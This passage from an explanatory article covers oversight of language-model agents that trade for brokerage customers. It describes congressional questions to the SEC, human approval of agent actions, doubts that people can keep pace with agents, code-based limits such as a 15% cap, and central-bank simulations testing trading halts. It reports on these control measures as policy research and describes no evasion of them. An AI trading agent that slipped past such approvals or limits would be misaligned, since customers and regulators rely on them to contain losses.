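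Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US Congress, asked the SEC in June whether it had required or recommended any limits on funding, positions or order sizes for services that let language-model agents trade for customers. They also asked whether a broker keeps all its usual duties when a customer uses an outside agent. Finder later found no report of a public reply from the SEC.

Webull's cloud service has a person approve everything an agent does, and Robinhood's does so by default, but Breeden doubts that people can keep up with agents this way. If she is right, these services will have to rely more on limits in code, and it would help to know what each limit costs and prevents. The most direct test is to run the same language models in the same market with and without a limit. Prediction Arena gave all its models the same 15% cap, so its results can't show how much money the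 cap saved or cost them.

Simulations could compare different thresholds for halting trading. The Bank of England is running experiments with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the BIS, an organization owned by central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden says this work can also explore guardrails. Researchers could replay one simulated crash with halts at 5%, 7% and 10%, which is impossible in a real market. The results would be reliable only to the extent that the simulated agents match the ones customers use, and customers can switch to a new model at any time.
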